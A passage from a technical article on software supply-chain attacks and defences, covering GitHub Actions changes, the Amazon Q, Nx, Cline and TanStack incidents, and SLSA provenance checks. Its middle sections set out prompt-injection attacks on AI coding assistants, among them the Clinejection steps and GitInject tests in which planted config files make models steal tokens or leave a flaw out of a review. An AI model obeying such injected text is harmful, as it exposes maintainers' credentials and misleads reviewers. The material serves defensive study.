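| The standard code-fetching action refuses outsiders' code in common privileged workflows | June 18 | Yes | Code fetched in other ways; jobs started by comments |
| Administrators can restrict who and what starts workflows | June 18, in preview | No | Anyone with write access can start one unless an administrator adds a rule |
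| Jobs that outsiders can start can't write to the default branch's cache | June 26 | Yes | Jobs started by pushes and schedules |
| Suspicious runs wait for approval | July 28 | Yes, in public repositories | Private repositories; runs that GitHub doesn't recognise as suspicious |
| A firewall logs outbound connections | July, in technical preview | No | It doesn't block anything |
| GitHub blocks `pull_request_target` | Scheduled for December 2 | Yes, in public repositories | Private repositories; workflows that an administrator allows |

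GitHub postponed the last change from November 2 and planned two trial blocks of two hours each so that maintainers could see which workflows would fail. Maintainers can exempt individual workflows from the block. They can also switch off the first protection with a setting called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which reviewers can search for when checking a project.

The approval requirement for suspicious runs is the closest match to GhostAction and wfx-loot, because GitHub introduced it in response to attackers pushing malicious workflows with stolen credentials. A collaborator has to approve the run through a logged-in web session, so a stolen token alone isn't enough. But GitHub hasn't disclosed how it detects suspicious runs or how often the detection is wrong, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026).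 The protection had been on for more than three months when the wfx-loot stealer ran in at least 1,835 public repositories, so it missed many malicious runs. It may have stopped others, but GitHub has published no figures.

In its March roadmap, GitHub proposed a more direct remedy, which would tie each secret to particular workflows so that a new or altered workflow couldn't receive it. GitHub also planned to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets. Until a project has these limits, the nearest substitute is an environment that requires approval.

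These GitHub defaults would not have protected LiteLLM's security scan in March, because it ran on CircleCI. InfoQ also notes that GitHub's automatic changes are the moderate ones, while trusted and staged publishing remain optional. A team that has changed nothing since 2025 may now be safer from outsiders' pull requests, but a hijacked scanner in its release job could still read the publishing token.

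## Limiting AI coding assistants

Separate jobs and short-lived credentials limit what any hijacked tool can do to a release. AI coding assistants need further limits, because an attacker may be able to control an assistant without altering it.

Attackers have exploited assistants in three ways. In July 2025, someone put malicious code into a release of Amazon Q. A month later, malware in the build tool Nx tried to use assistants already on its victims' computers. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised release of the assistant Cline, probably after manipulating a bot that sorted Cline's bug reports.

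### Amazon Q: a poisoned release

Amazon Q Developer is an assistant that runs in code editors. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, builds it with CodeBuild, its own pipeline service. AWS (2025) reports that researchers found a way to use a pull request to copy the build machine's memory and steal the token CodeBuild used to access a project's code.

Amazon Q's token had more permissions than it should have, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). An attacker used it to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the pipeline automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the code from running. AWS then replaced the token and released a clean version.

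iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports the intruder's claim that the code would not have wiped anyone's computer, but that the same access could have delivered real wipe commands or a program to steal information. Intruders have reasons to exaggerate, but this claim is plausible, since anyone who can get broken code into a release can probably get working code into one.

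The defences are the same as for a poisoned scanner, but delaying updates takes an extra step. Many code editors update extensions automatically, so the user has to turn this off first.

### Nx: malware that used local assistants

The attack on Nx began with an ordinary mistake in a workflow that the developers added on August 21, 2025, to check pull request titles. The workflow used the privileged trigger `pull_request_target` and pasted the title into a shell command, so an outsider could run commands by putting them in a title. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developers removed the workflow from the main branch almost immediately, but the attacker opened a pull request against an old branch that still had it. GitHub now takes such workflows only from the main branch, which would have prevented the attacker from using the old one.

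In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains that Nx still had GitHub's older default setting, so the workflow's token could write to the repository. The attacker used this token to create a branch with an altered script and start the publishing workflow there. The script stole Nx's npm token, which the attacker used to publish malicious packages on August 26. The packages stayed online for four hours by Nx's count, or just over five according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025).

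The packages searched each victim's computer for credentials, tried to get assistants such as Claude and Gemini to help, and uploaded what they found to a public GitHub repository. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search for and steal data. Some versions of Nx's editor extension ran the newest Nx package automatically, so a developer could have been affected without choosing to install it.

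The malware already had the user's permissions, so the assistants probably gave it little extra access. They may have helped it recognise credentials in unexpected places. Uninstalling the assistants would have left the same credentials on the computer for an ordinary program to find. Strumpflohner therefore advises developers to use a credential manager and avoid storing tokens in plain text in configuration files.

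Nx also moved to trusted publishing and began requiring a person to approve every release with a second login step. It now requires approval for all pipeline runs started by outsiders, too.

### Cline: a bot misled by an issue title

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added a bot that used Anthropic's Claude to sort new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the bot could read the code and edit issues but had no publishing token. However, it shared a cache with the workflow that published test versions of Cline every night.

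The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, described how an attacker could use this:

1. Open an issue with instructions for the bot in its title, which the workflow copied into the bot's prompt.
2. Have the bot run the attacker's code.
3. Push the legitimate files out of the cache and save malicious ones in their place.
4. Wait for the nightly release to load those files, then steal its publishing tokens.

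Khan tried the first two steps in a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the code every time. Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, tried several times to reach Cline, and published the details on February 9. Cline says it removed the bot within 30 minutes of publication.

While replacing its tokens, Cline then deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The developers checked npm's list of tokens for their organisation, but it was empty even though the exposed token still worked. They could have discovered this by trying to log in with the old token.

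The next day, an anonymous person told Khan they had working tokens for Cline. Khan warned the company, which replied that it had replaced everything. At 11:26 UTC on February 17, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Its only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

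The attacker's most likely route to the token was the bot, which was open to anyone and led directly to the nightly workflow, though this isn't certain. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release between January 31 and February 3 that looked like cache tampering, but couldn't tell how the intruder got in.

GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the incident as low severity. That seems fair because the release installed an unwanted but legitimate program, although the same token could have been used to publish a credential stealer.

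Several limits could have stopped the attack before it reached a publishing token. The bot could have run without a shell, which it didn't need to label issues, and the nightly release could have downloaded its packages instead of taking them from a cache. GitHub's June 2026 limit on writing to the cache would also have blocked this route.

Cline required a maintainer's approval for its production releases, but this gave little protection because the nightly tokens could publish production versions too. npm tied its token to the package, and the extension marketplaces tied theirs to the publisher. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name and account.

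### How common these mistakes and attacks are

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for similar mistakes in 13,392 workflows that use AI-related actions. Their program checks whether text that outsiders can write, such as an issue title, reaches an assistant's prompt or a script that acts on the assistant's answer. It reported 519 possible flaws. The researchers judged 496 of them exploitable, and 343 were previously unknown. The exploitable flaws affect at most about one in 27 of the workflows.

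Removing an assistant's tools does not prevent all of these attacks. In the repository for OpenAI's Codex, one job asked the model to choose labels for an issue, and another job applied them. An outsider who influenced the model's answer could therefore change the labels even if the model couldn't run any commands. A job that acts on a model's answer should check it first, for example by accepting only labels from a fixed list.

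Wang and colleagues also found that only 21 of 1,033 actions listed or described as AI-related let a project control who could start them. This proportion somewhat exaggerates the problem, because 301 of those actions did not use a language model.

Attacks seem much rarer than flaws. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that an assistant would receive but a person viewing the page wouldn't see. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular kind of assistant that the project ran, and nine named its tools or output fields.

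The true number is higher because the search covered only hidden text and would have missed instructions in a visible issue title, as in the attack Khan described. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some in issues that the maintainers had closed. An assistant that reads old issues could still come across them.

### GitInject's tests on live workflows

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed public test of assistants in pipelines. They ran real GitHub workflows in repositories created for each test and deleted afterward. They tested assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline in five workflows, using 11 attacks and running each attack five times against each model they tried it on.

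Some attacks were designed to steal credentials or find the names of private repositories. Others were designed to make a code reviewer overlook a security flaw or to run up the project's model bill. The researchers tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 worked against at least one model. Every provider's assistant was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

On GitHub, all five runs of each test gave the same result. This could mean the attacks depended on their exact wording, so the researchers had another model reword two of them ten times each. All the reworded versions worked against Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the instructions were in a configuration file, but none worked when they were in a pull request's description.

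The researchers tested 69 combinations of attack, model and task on GitHub and in three simulators. Only 14 worked on GitHub. The simulator AgentDojo predicted four of those 14, and the other two simulators predicted none. The simulators lacked the credentials and files that exist on a real runner. A team that relied on one of them could have concluded that a vulnerable workflow was safe.

Simulation can also raise false alarms. In one attack, Claude moved a release tag to code that nobody had reviewed. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started when the researchers tried it from an outsider's copy of the repository. Someone with a stolen maintainer account could still use it.

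### Why configuration files worked better than descriptions

Many assistants read project instructions from a file such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`. Developers use this file to explain how the project works, so the assistant's software presents it to the model as instructions to follow. But a workflow that fetches a pull request for review also fetches the contributor's version of the file. The model then receives an outsider's text as if it came from the project's developers, before anyone has accepted the contribution.

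If the outsider puts the same text in the pull request's description, the model receives it as part of the material to review. Newer models often don't follow instructions placed there. Isbarov and colleagues directly compared the two methods 14 times, using the seven models that followed at least one configuration file. In ten of those comparisons, the text worked in the configuration file but not in the description.

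One attack that needed no shell command or stolen credential shows why restricting an assistant's commands isn't enough. Researchers submitted a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a configuration file saying that another team would check that kind of code. Claude followed the file and left the flaw out of its review, though it reported the flaw when the file was absent.

Using `pull_request` instead of `pull_request_target` limits the damage, but the contributor's configuration file still reaches the runner. Under `pull_request`, GitHub also withholds secrets from jobs started by forks, and an assistant usually needs a secret key to call its model, so projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' code have a reason to choose the riskier trigger. The researchers switched Google's workflow to `pull_request_target` for their tests, an option that Google documents with a security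 warning.

Two of the configuration-file attacks also worked in all five runs on GitLab and Hugging Face. Stealing a token through the description worked every time on Hugging Face too, although it always failed against Claude on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face workflow did not separate the description from trusted instructions. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't show how either company's own assistant would behave.

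### Which models resisted

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It leaves out the attacks that ran up a bill and a few tests of GPT-4o mini in Cline's workflow.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
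| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks. They were the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that newer models may resist such attacks better. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed the instructions in both files. Two attacks are also too few to show a trend.

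### Choosing defences for an AI reviewer

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that used pull requests. They also gave the assistants five ordinary review tasks to see whether the defences prevented useful work.

| Defence | Useful tasks that worked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the job's token with the fetched code | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
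| Restrict the assistant's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Cheap combination of these three measures | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Author filter: review only trusted people's contributions | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Cheap combination plus author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Stop the assistant from merging code | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

Every project that fetches code with GitHub's standard checkout action should consider setting `persist-credentials: false`. This stops the action from saving the job's token where an assistant could find it. The setting blocked three attacks and had no drawbacks in these tests. A job that later pushes changes will need to get its token another way.

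The cheap combination blocks seven of the nine attacks, but it also blocks one useful task. Neither of the remaining attacks steals a credential; one uses the description to persuade the reviewer to accept flawed code, and the other runs up the model bill. The billing attack cost up to $1.11 per pull request with Claude Opus 4.7, so a spending limit would contain it. A person can guard against the misleading review by checking the code before merging it.

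By these figures, removing Markdown files and not saving the token would together have left the same two attacks. Restricting tools is still worthwhile because the tests didn't cover every kind of configuration file. Gemini's command-line program, for example, can also load commands from TOML files, which a Markdown filter would miss.

The author filter alone did better than the low-overhead combination, blocking all nine attacks while losing one task. Using both lost a second task and blocked nothing more. But every attack in the test came from an outsider. The filter wouldn't stop an attack from a trusted contributor's stolen account or from a malicious configuration file that the project had already merged.

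The filter's effect depends on how many of a project's pull requests come from outsiders. A project loses a tenth of its automatic reviews if outsiders open 10 percent of its pull requests, and nine-tenths if they open 90 percent.

A company project with few outside contributors should therefore start with the author filter and the token setting. It could add the other two measures if it is worried about stolen accounts and can accept losing another task. A public project that wants automatic reviews for outsiders should use the cheap combination, a spending limit and human review before merging. A maintainer could also approve each outsider's run. This prevents an attack if the maintainer spots it and refuses the run, but an approved run exposes the assistant as before.

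Removing the assistant's permission to merge code did not stop any of the nine attacks. Each still produced a stolen credential, a misleading review or a bill. The limit is still sensible because a misleading review does less harm when a person decides whether to merge the code.

### How far to trust the results

Five runs are too few to show that an attack almost never works. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the highest success rate consistent with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is about:

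*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96

If an attack fails in all five runs, the upper limit on its true success rate is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43 percent. Bringing that limit below 5 percent would take 73 failures in a row. By the same method, an attack that worked in all five runs might have a true success rate as low as 57 percent.

This matters because an attacker can try again with little effort. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, all five attempts in a test would fail 59 percent of the time. But an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

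The products may also have changed. Isbarov and colleagues reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing the attacks, but they don't say what each provider fixed. They warn that any result may now be out of date. Their code is public, so a team can repeat the tests on a copy of its own workflow, using credentials that don't give access to anything valuable.

More recent models did better in a narrower test. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo gave the 43 attacks they had found to five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They recorded the models' tool calls but did not run them. Four models never carried out an attack, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest, carried out all or part of eight (19 percent).

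Seven of those eight attacks targeted bots that sort issues. Projects have good reason to use a small, fast model for sorting because the bot runs on every new issue. A stronger model doesn't fully solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted partly by giving no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which would have left those issues unsorted.

These tests used text in issues and pull requests, not configuration files, and ran each attack only once on each model. They therefore don't show whether newer models would resist the method that worked best in *GitInject*.

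Removing hidden comments stopped every attack that had worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. But two-thirds of the hidden text addressed to AI that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments came from projects instructing their own assistants. Removing all hidden text would break those projects' systems, so the researchers recommend removing only what outsiders wrote. They also advise projects to check who wrote any note that approves a change or skips a test, because anyone who can comment could copy the note's format.

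### Assistants on developers' computers

An assistant on a developer's computer may have access to private code, cloud logins and the keys used to push changes. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether malicious instructions could make such an assistant run harmful commands. They hid the instructions in rule files, which tell an assistant how to write code and which developers often copy from the internet.

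The researchers tried 314 attacks on two code editors with AI assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code. In the one project on which they tested every combination of editor and model, the success rates were:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen automatically by the editor | 83% | Not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 41% |

The highest rate across all five projects was 84 percent, for Cursor with automatic model selection. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instructions in almost twice as many attacks in Cursor as in Copilot, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

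Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful even if the assistant carried out only part of it. In about 90 percent of the successful attacks they checked by hand, the assistant did everything the attacker intended. But the results depended heavily on wording. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, some changes to how the file presented the instructions cut the number of successes to one or none.

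These figures describe products from 2025 with automatic approval on, so the assistants could run commands without asking. Requiring approval gives the developer a chance to stop a harmful command. But developers may stop reading the requests if they get too many, and some assistants don't ask about every command. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that hidden instructions could exploit search and display commands such as `find`, `grep` and `echo`, which could run without confirmation. Automatic approval is safest on a disposable machine or in a container with no valuable credentials.

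Opening a project can be enough to expose a developer to an attack. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* reports that researchers at Wiz found that a malicious repository could use Amazon Q to steal a developer's cloud credentials. The Amazon Q extension ran commands from the project's configuration files. SC Media says this happened without the user's consent, while AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the user first had to agree to trust the project. Both may be right, since a developer could trust a project without knowing that this would run commands. AWS released a fix on May 12, 2026, about three weeks after learning of the flaw.

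A team that delays routine extension updates should make an exception for security fixes like this one.

Connected tools can give an assistant access to even more data. Many assistants use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside services. Nakibly and Babo cite an earlier demonstration in which an assistant read a malicious public issue through such a connection to GitHub and leaked the contents of private repositories. To limit such leaks, an assistant working on a public project should have a token for that project alone, with write access only if its task requires it.

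Developers also shouldn't keep release credentials on the computers where they run assistants. Even if the project uses trusted publishing and has no token to steal, the assistant might be able to push code or start a release with the developer's GitHub login. A release should therefore also need approval from a second person whose account the assistant can't reach.

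## Checking where a release came from

People who download a release can't see whether the project has limited what its tools and assistants can reach, but they can check a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source, workflow and build system produced a file. This check works well against an attacker who uploads a package with a stolen token. It failed in May 2026 against attackers who got into a release job at TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications.

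### What an attestation records

The most widely used format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a build and its provenance are protected. SLSA defines these fields:

| Field | What it records | What a user should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Name and hash of each file the build produced | Compare the hash with the downloaded file |
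| `predicateType` | The format of the rest of the statement | Confirm that it is SLSA provenance |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, such as a GitHub Actions workflow | Use it to interpret the parameters |
| `externalParameters` | Inputs that someone outside the build platform chose, such as the repository and branch | Compare every value with a policy and reject unexpected ones |
| `internalParameters` | Settings that the platform chose | Keep for investigations |
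| `resolvedDependencies` | Files the build fetched, including the exact source commit | Check the commit, but expect gaps in the list |
| `builder` | The platform that ran the build and wrote the statement, and optionally its version and components | Compare the platform's `id` with the policy |
| `metadata` | The run's identifier, start time and end time | Use the identifier to find the run's logs |
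| `byproducts` | Logs and similar files | Keep for investigations |

An attestation's list of dependencies may be incomplete even at SLSA's highest build level. The attestation also omits what a job reads from or writes to a cache, because SLSA relies on the platform named in `builder` to keep caches safe. A build that loads a poisoned cache can therefore produce the same attestation as a clean one, apart from the file's hash and the details of the run.

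### How Sigstore signs an attestation

If a project stored a signing key as a pipeline secret, attackers would have one more credential to steal. Sigstore, a free signing service that npm and PyPI both use, gives each job a temporary key instead:

1. The job creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures.
2. It gets an identity token from the pipeline service, which states the repository and workflow that are running.
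3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The job signs the attestation, records the signature in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key.

A user checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. The log entry shows that the job signed before the certificate expired. A project can also search the log for signatures that carry its name but that it didn't make.

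This leaves no long-lived signing key to steal. But the certificate identifies only the workflow, and a malicious program running in the job can go through the same four steps if it gets the identity token.

### What each SLSA level requires

SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The build platform automatically records how it made the package. The record may be incomplete or unsigned. | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
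| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record, and users check that it is authentic. | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the build's own steps. | Changes to the package during the build |

Anyone can forge a Level 1 record. Forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though SLSA warns that this may be easy. SLSA recommends Level 3 for most software releases but says that existing build platforms usually need major changes to reach it.

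SLSA (2025) released the current version, 1.2, in November 2025. Early versions had a single scale from 1 to 4, so a project that claims only "SLSA 3" should explain which version and track it means. The attestation format has its own version number. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* notes that the format is still called v1 under SLSA 1.2, so a "v1" label doesn't mean an attestation is out of date.

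Version 1.2 of SLSA added a source track, which covers how a project accepts changes to its code. At Source Level 1, the project uses version control. Level 2 covers history and provenance, and Level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls, such as branch protection rules. Level 4 requires a second person to review each change. A well-protected build can still package badly reviewed code, so a user who cares about both the build and the source needs an attestation for each.

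In late November 2026, SLSA was still drafting two more tracks. One would help detect tampering with the machine that runs a build. The other would record how an organisation checks the outside packages it uses, and at the track's highest level, a hostile package could not alter that record.

### Recording each step with in-toto

SLSA provenance describes a build as a whole. But a release may pass through separate jobs for scanning, building and publishing, and an attacker could change the file between jobs. The in-toto framework, which supplies the outer format of SLSA's attestations, can cover the whole sequence. Its maintainers wrote on SLSA's blog in 2023 that many users knew it only as a format and didn't realise it also defines how to verify a series of steps.

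The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files should pass between them. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. A user checks that the right party signed each record and that the files leaving the build have the same hashes as the files entering the publish job.

in-toto is most useful when each step has its own machine and signing identity. If all the steps share a job, malware in that job may be able to sign for every one of them. The extra records also take work to set up, which is hard to justify for a small package with one build job.

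### Comparing a release with a policy

Before checking a release, a team needs to write down what a genuine one should look like. For a TanStack Router package, the policy might be:

| Item | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Repository | `TanStack/router` |
| Workflow | `release.yml` |
| Branch | `main` |
| Builder | GitHub Actions, on a runner hosted by GitHub |
| Signer | A Sigstore certificate issued to that workflow |

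The team can then check each new version before installing it:

1. Compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with the hash in `subject`. If they differ, the attestation belongs to some other file.
2. Check the signature, the certificate and the log entry.
3. Compare the repository, workflow, branch and builder with the policy. The signer must also be one that the team accepts for that builder. GitHub can sign for builds on GitHub Actions, for example, but not for builds on Google's service.
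4. Reject the release if the attestation is missing or any value differs.

Programs such as the open-source `slsa-verifier` can do most of this automatically, but someone still has to supply the expected values. These should come from the project's documentation or from earlier releases the team trusts. Copying them from the attestation being checked would make the comparison worthless.

A team that stops after the second step has learned very little. An attacker can put malicious code in a new GitHub repository, build it with an ordinary workflow and get a valid Sigstore signature. The attestation would correctly name the attacker's repository, and the team would discover that this is the wrong repository only in the third step.

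The third step also helps against dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a malicious package under a name that a company uses internally, so that the company's installer fetches it by mistake. It helps because the attacker can't produce provenance from the company's repository.

Large organisations may depend on thousands of packages, and checking every attestation for each one takes a lot of work. SLSA therefore suggests that one trusted verifier do the checks and publish a signed summary. Users then check only the summary, but they must trust the verifier's policy.

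### How attackers published malicious TanStack packages

TanStack's post-mortem (Linsley, 2026) describes an attack that took about 26 hours from preparation to publication. At 17:16 UTC on May 10, the attacker forked the TanStack Router repository and renamed the fork "configuration" to make it harder to find in a list of forks. That evening, the attacker committed a script of about 30,000 lines under the made-up identity "claude"; Anthropic's model of that name was not involved.

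At 10:49 the next morning, the attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build". TanStack's ordinary tests did not run because GitHub required a maintainer's approval for a first-time contributor. But a workflow that measured the finished library's size used the privileged trigger `pull_request_target`, which skips that approval. It fetched and built the contributor's code, and at 11:11 it ran the malicious script.

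The workflow's author had anticipated some of the danger. They separated the job that ran outsiders' code from the one that posted comments, and noted in the file that the first job should have only read access. However, GitHub's caching action saves files with a different token, which the workflow's permission settings don't affect, so the job could still write to the cache it shared with TanStack's main branch.

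At 11:29 the job saved 1.1 gigabytes of packages to the cache, under the name that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker changed the pull request so it contained no files, closed it and deleted the branch. When Linsley published the post-mortem, he still wanted to confirm from the logs that this job had called the caching action. The timing and the matching name make it very likely that it had.

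Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated bug fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the attacker's programs ran during the build. They ran a script, copied word for word from the tj-actions attack of March 2025, that searched the runner's memory for the identity token the workflow used for trusted publishing.

The project's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malware used the token to upload packages directly to npm at 19:20:39. A second merge had already started another release run, which loaded the same cache and published a second set at 19:26:14. The attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

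All 42 packages were at risk because one workflow could publish them all. For this reason, developers quoted in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* called trusted publishing a double-edged sword.

An outside researcher posted a detailed public warning at about 19:50, half an hour after the first packages appeared. TanStack had no alerts of its own. npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, so TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the packages. It marked them as unsafe and asked npm's staff to take them down.

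### What the packages did to their users

Each malicious package listed an extra dependency that appeared to come from TanStack's repository. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), it was an impostor commit from the attacker's fork. During installation, npm fetched that commit and ran its installation script, which started the credential stealer and then deliberately exited with an error. Because the dependency was optional, npm discarded it and left no trace in the folder where it keeps installed packages.

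The stealer collected cloud keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys. It sent them through a messaging app's encrypted file service, so the attacker had no server that could be shut down. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained, and published infected versions of those too.

npm has since made this harder. Ose and Steindler write that version 12 turns off installation scripts and dependencies from Git addresses by default, and the TanStack packages needed both.

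TanStack removed the privileged trigger, switched off its caches and pinned its actions, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. It replaced the trigger with `workflow_run`, which is an improvement only if the new workflow treats files from outsiders as untrusted. GitHub's cache restriction of June 26, more than six weeks after the attack, would have stopped the pull request's job from writing to the cache that the release job used.

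### The spread to Mistral AI and other projects

The worm soon reached packages unrelated to TanStack. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, reports at least 169 affected packages and 373 malicious versions by May 12, including 65 packages from the automation company UiPath. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) adds that the attackers moved from npm to PyPI within hours. The affected AI packages included guardrails-ai, a Python package that checks language model output, and Mistral AI's official libraries for calling its models.

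Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the compromise of the company's packages to a developer's infected device and reports no effect on its infrastructure. The attackers published nine malicious versions of three npm packages, but these were harmless because they tried to run a file that didn't exist.

The Python version, mistralai 2.4.6, did work. On Linux, it downloaded and ran a credential stealer as soon as a program imported the package. This version was available on PyPI for two to four hours.

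The worm also led to extortion. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders got into the monitoring company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

### Did TanStack's build meet Level 3?

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations, because the malware had signed them with the release workflow's real identity. Several reports went further and described them as valid at SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA rejected this in a detailed reply, which lists three Level 3 rules that the build broke:

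| Level 3 rule | What happened at TanStack |
|---|---|
| A build can't put false entries in a cache that another build uses | The pull request's job saved the files that the release job loaded |
| A build can't reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance | The malware took the signing identity from the runner's memory |
| A build can't influence the environment of a later one | Files from the morning's job ran in the evening's releases |

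The first and third rules concern the same poisoned cache, so there were two separate failures, either of which rules out Level 3. The build still met Level 2, since it ran on a hosted platform that produced signed provenance.

The Level 3 label would have been wrong even without an attack. SLSA's blog described npm's provenance as Level 2 when GitHub introduced it in 2023. The reports' error may have come from assuming that a valid attestation from GitHub's own machines must have the highest grade.

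SLSA also argues that a platform meeting Level 3 would have prevented this attack. That is true almost by definition, because Level 3 forbids cache poisoning. It is less clear how easily a project on GitHub can reach Level 3. SLSA says developers have to run their build through a shared, reusable workflow, which keeps the signing identity away from the project's own build steps. Users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

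Moving the signing elsewhere doesn't make the cache safe. Other jobs on the main branch can still write to it under GitHub's June restriction, so on a strict reading, a release that loads this cache breaks the first rule. A team that wants Level 3 should build its releases without a shared cache, whatever level its build service is labeled.

The framework also doesn't cover whether a workflow's triggers are safe. At Level 3, TanStack's size-measuring workflow would still have run a stranger's code, and the attacker could have looked for other things to steal. SLSA describes provenance as evidence of what happened and leaves users to set their own policy on whether that was good enough.

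### Could a stricter policy have caught it?

The policy for TanStack Router given earlier would have accepted all the malicious versions because their repository, workflow, branch and builder were correct. SLSA suggests adding source attestations, which help against unreviewed code, but they would not have helped here. The two changes that started the releases were legitimate fixes, and the malicious files were never in the main branch.

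Unusually, both release runs ended in failure even though packages appeared on npm while they were running. The attestation contains the run's identifier, so a user could have looked up the result. Standard verification tools don't do this. SLSA recommends that projects set up an alert for any package that a failed run publishes.

SLSA estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since the public warning came half an hour after the first upload and much of the remaining delay came from getting npm to remove the packages. An automatic response might have done more. The first run ended at 19:20:47, more than five minutes before the second set of packages appeared, so cancelling the other run at once would have prevented about half of the malicious versions.

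The alert also depends on the attacker making a mistake. Linsley admits that TanStack was lucky the malware broke the tests, and that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. npm's staged publishing would have been a stronger defence, because the malware couldn't have given a maintainer's approval.

### What a check would have shown for each attack

How much a provenance check helps depends on how the attackers published the release:

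| Release | How the attackers published it | Attestation | Likely result of a policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Apparently a direct upload with a stolen PyPI credential | None | Nothing to check |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Trivy's own release pipeline, with altered build instructions | None reported | Correct repository and workflow, suspicious commit |
| 84 TanStack versions | Malware inside the release job | Valid, Build Level 2 | Pass |
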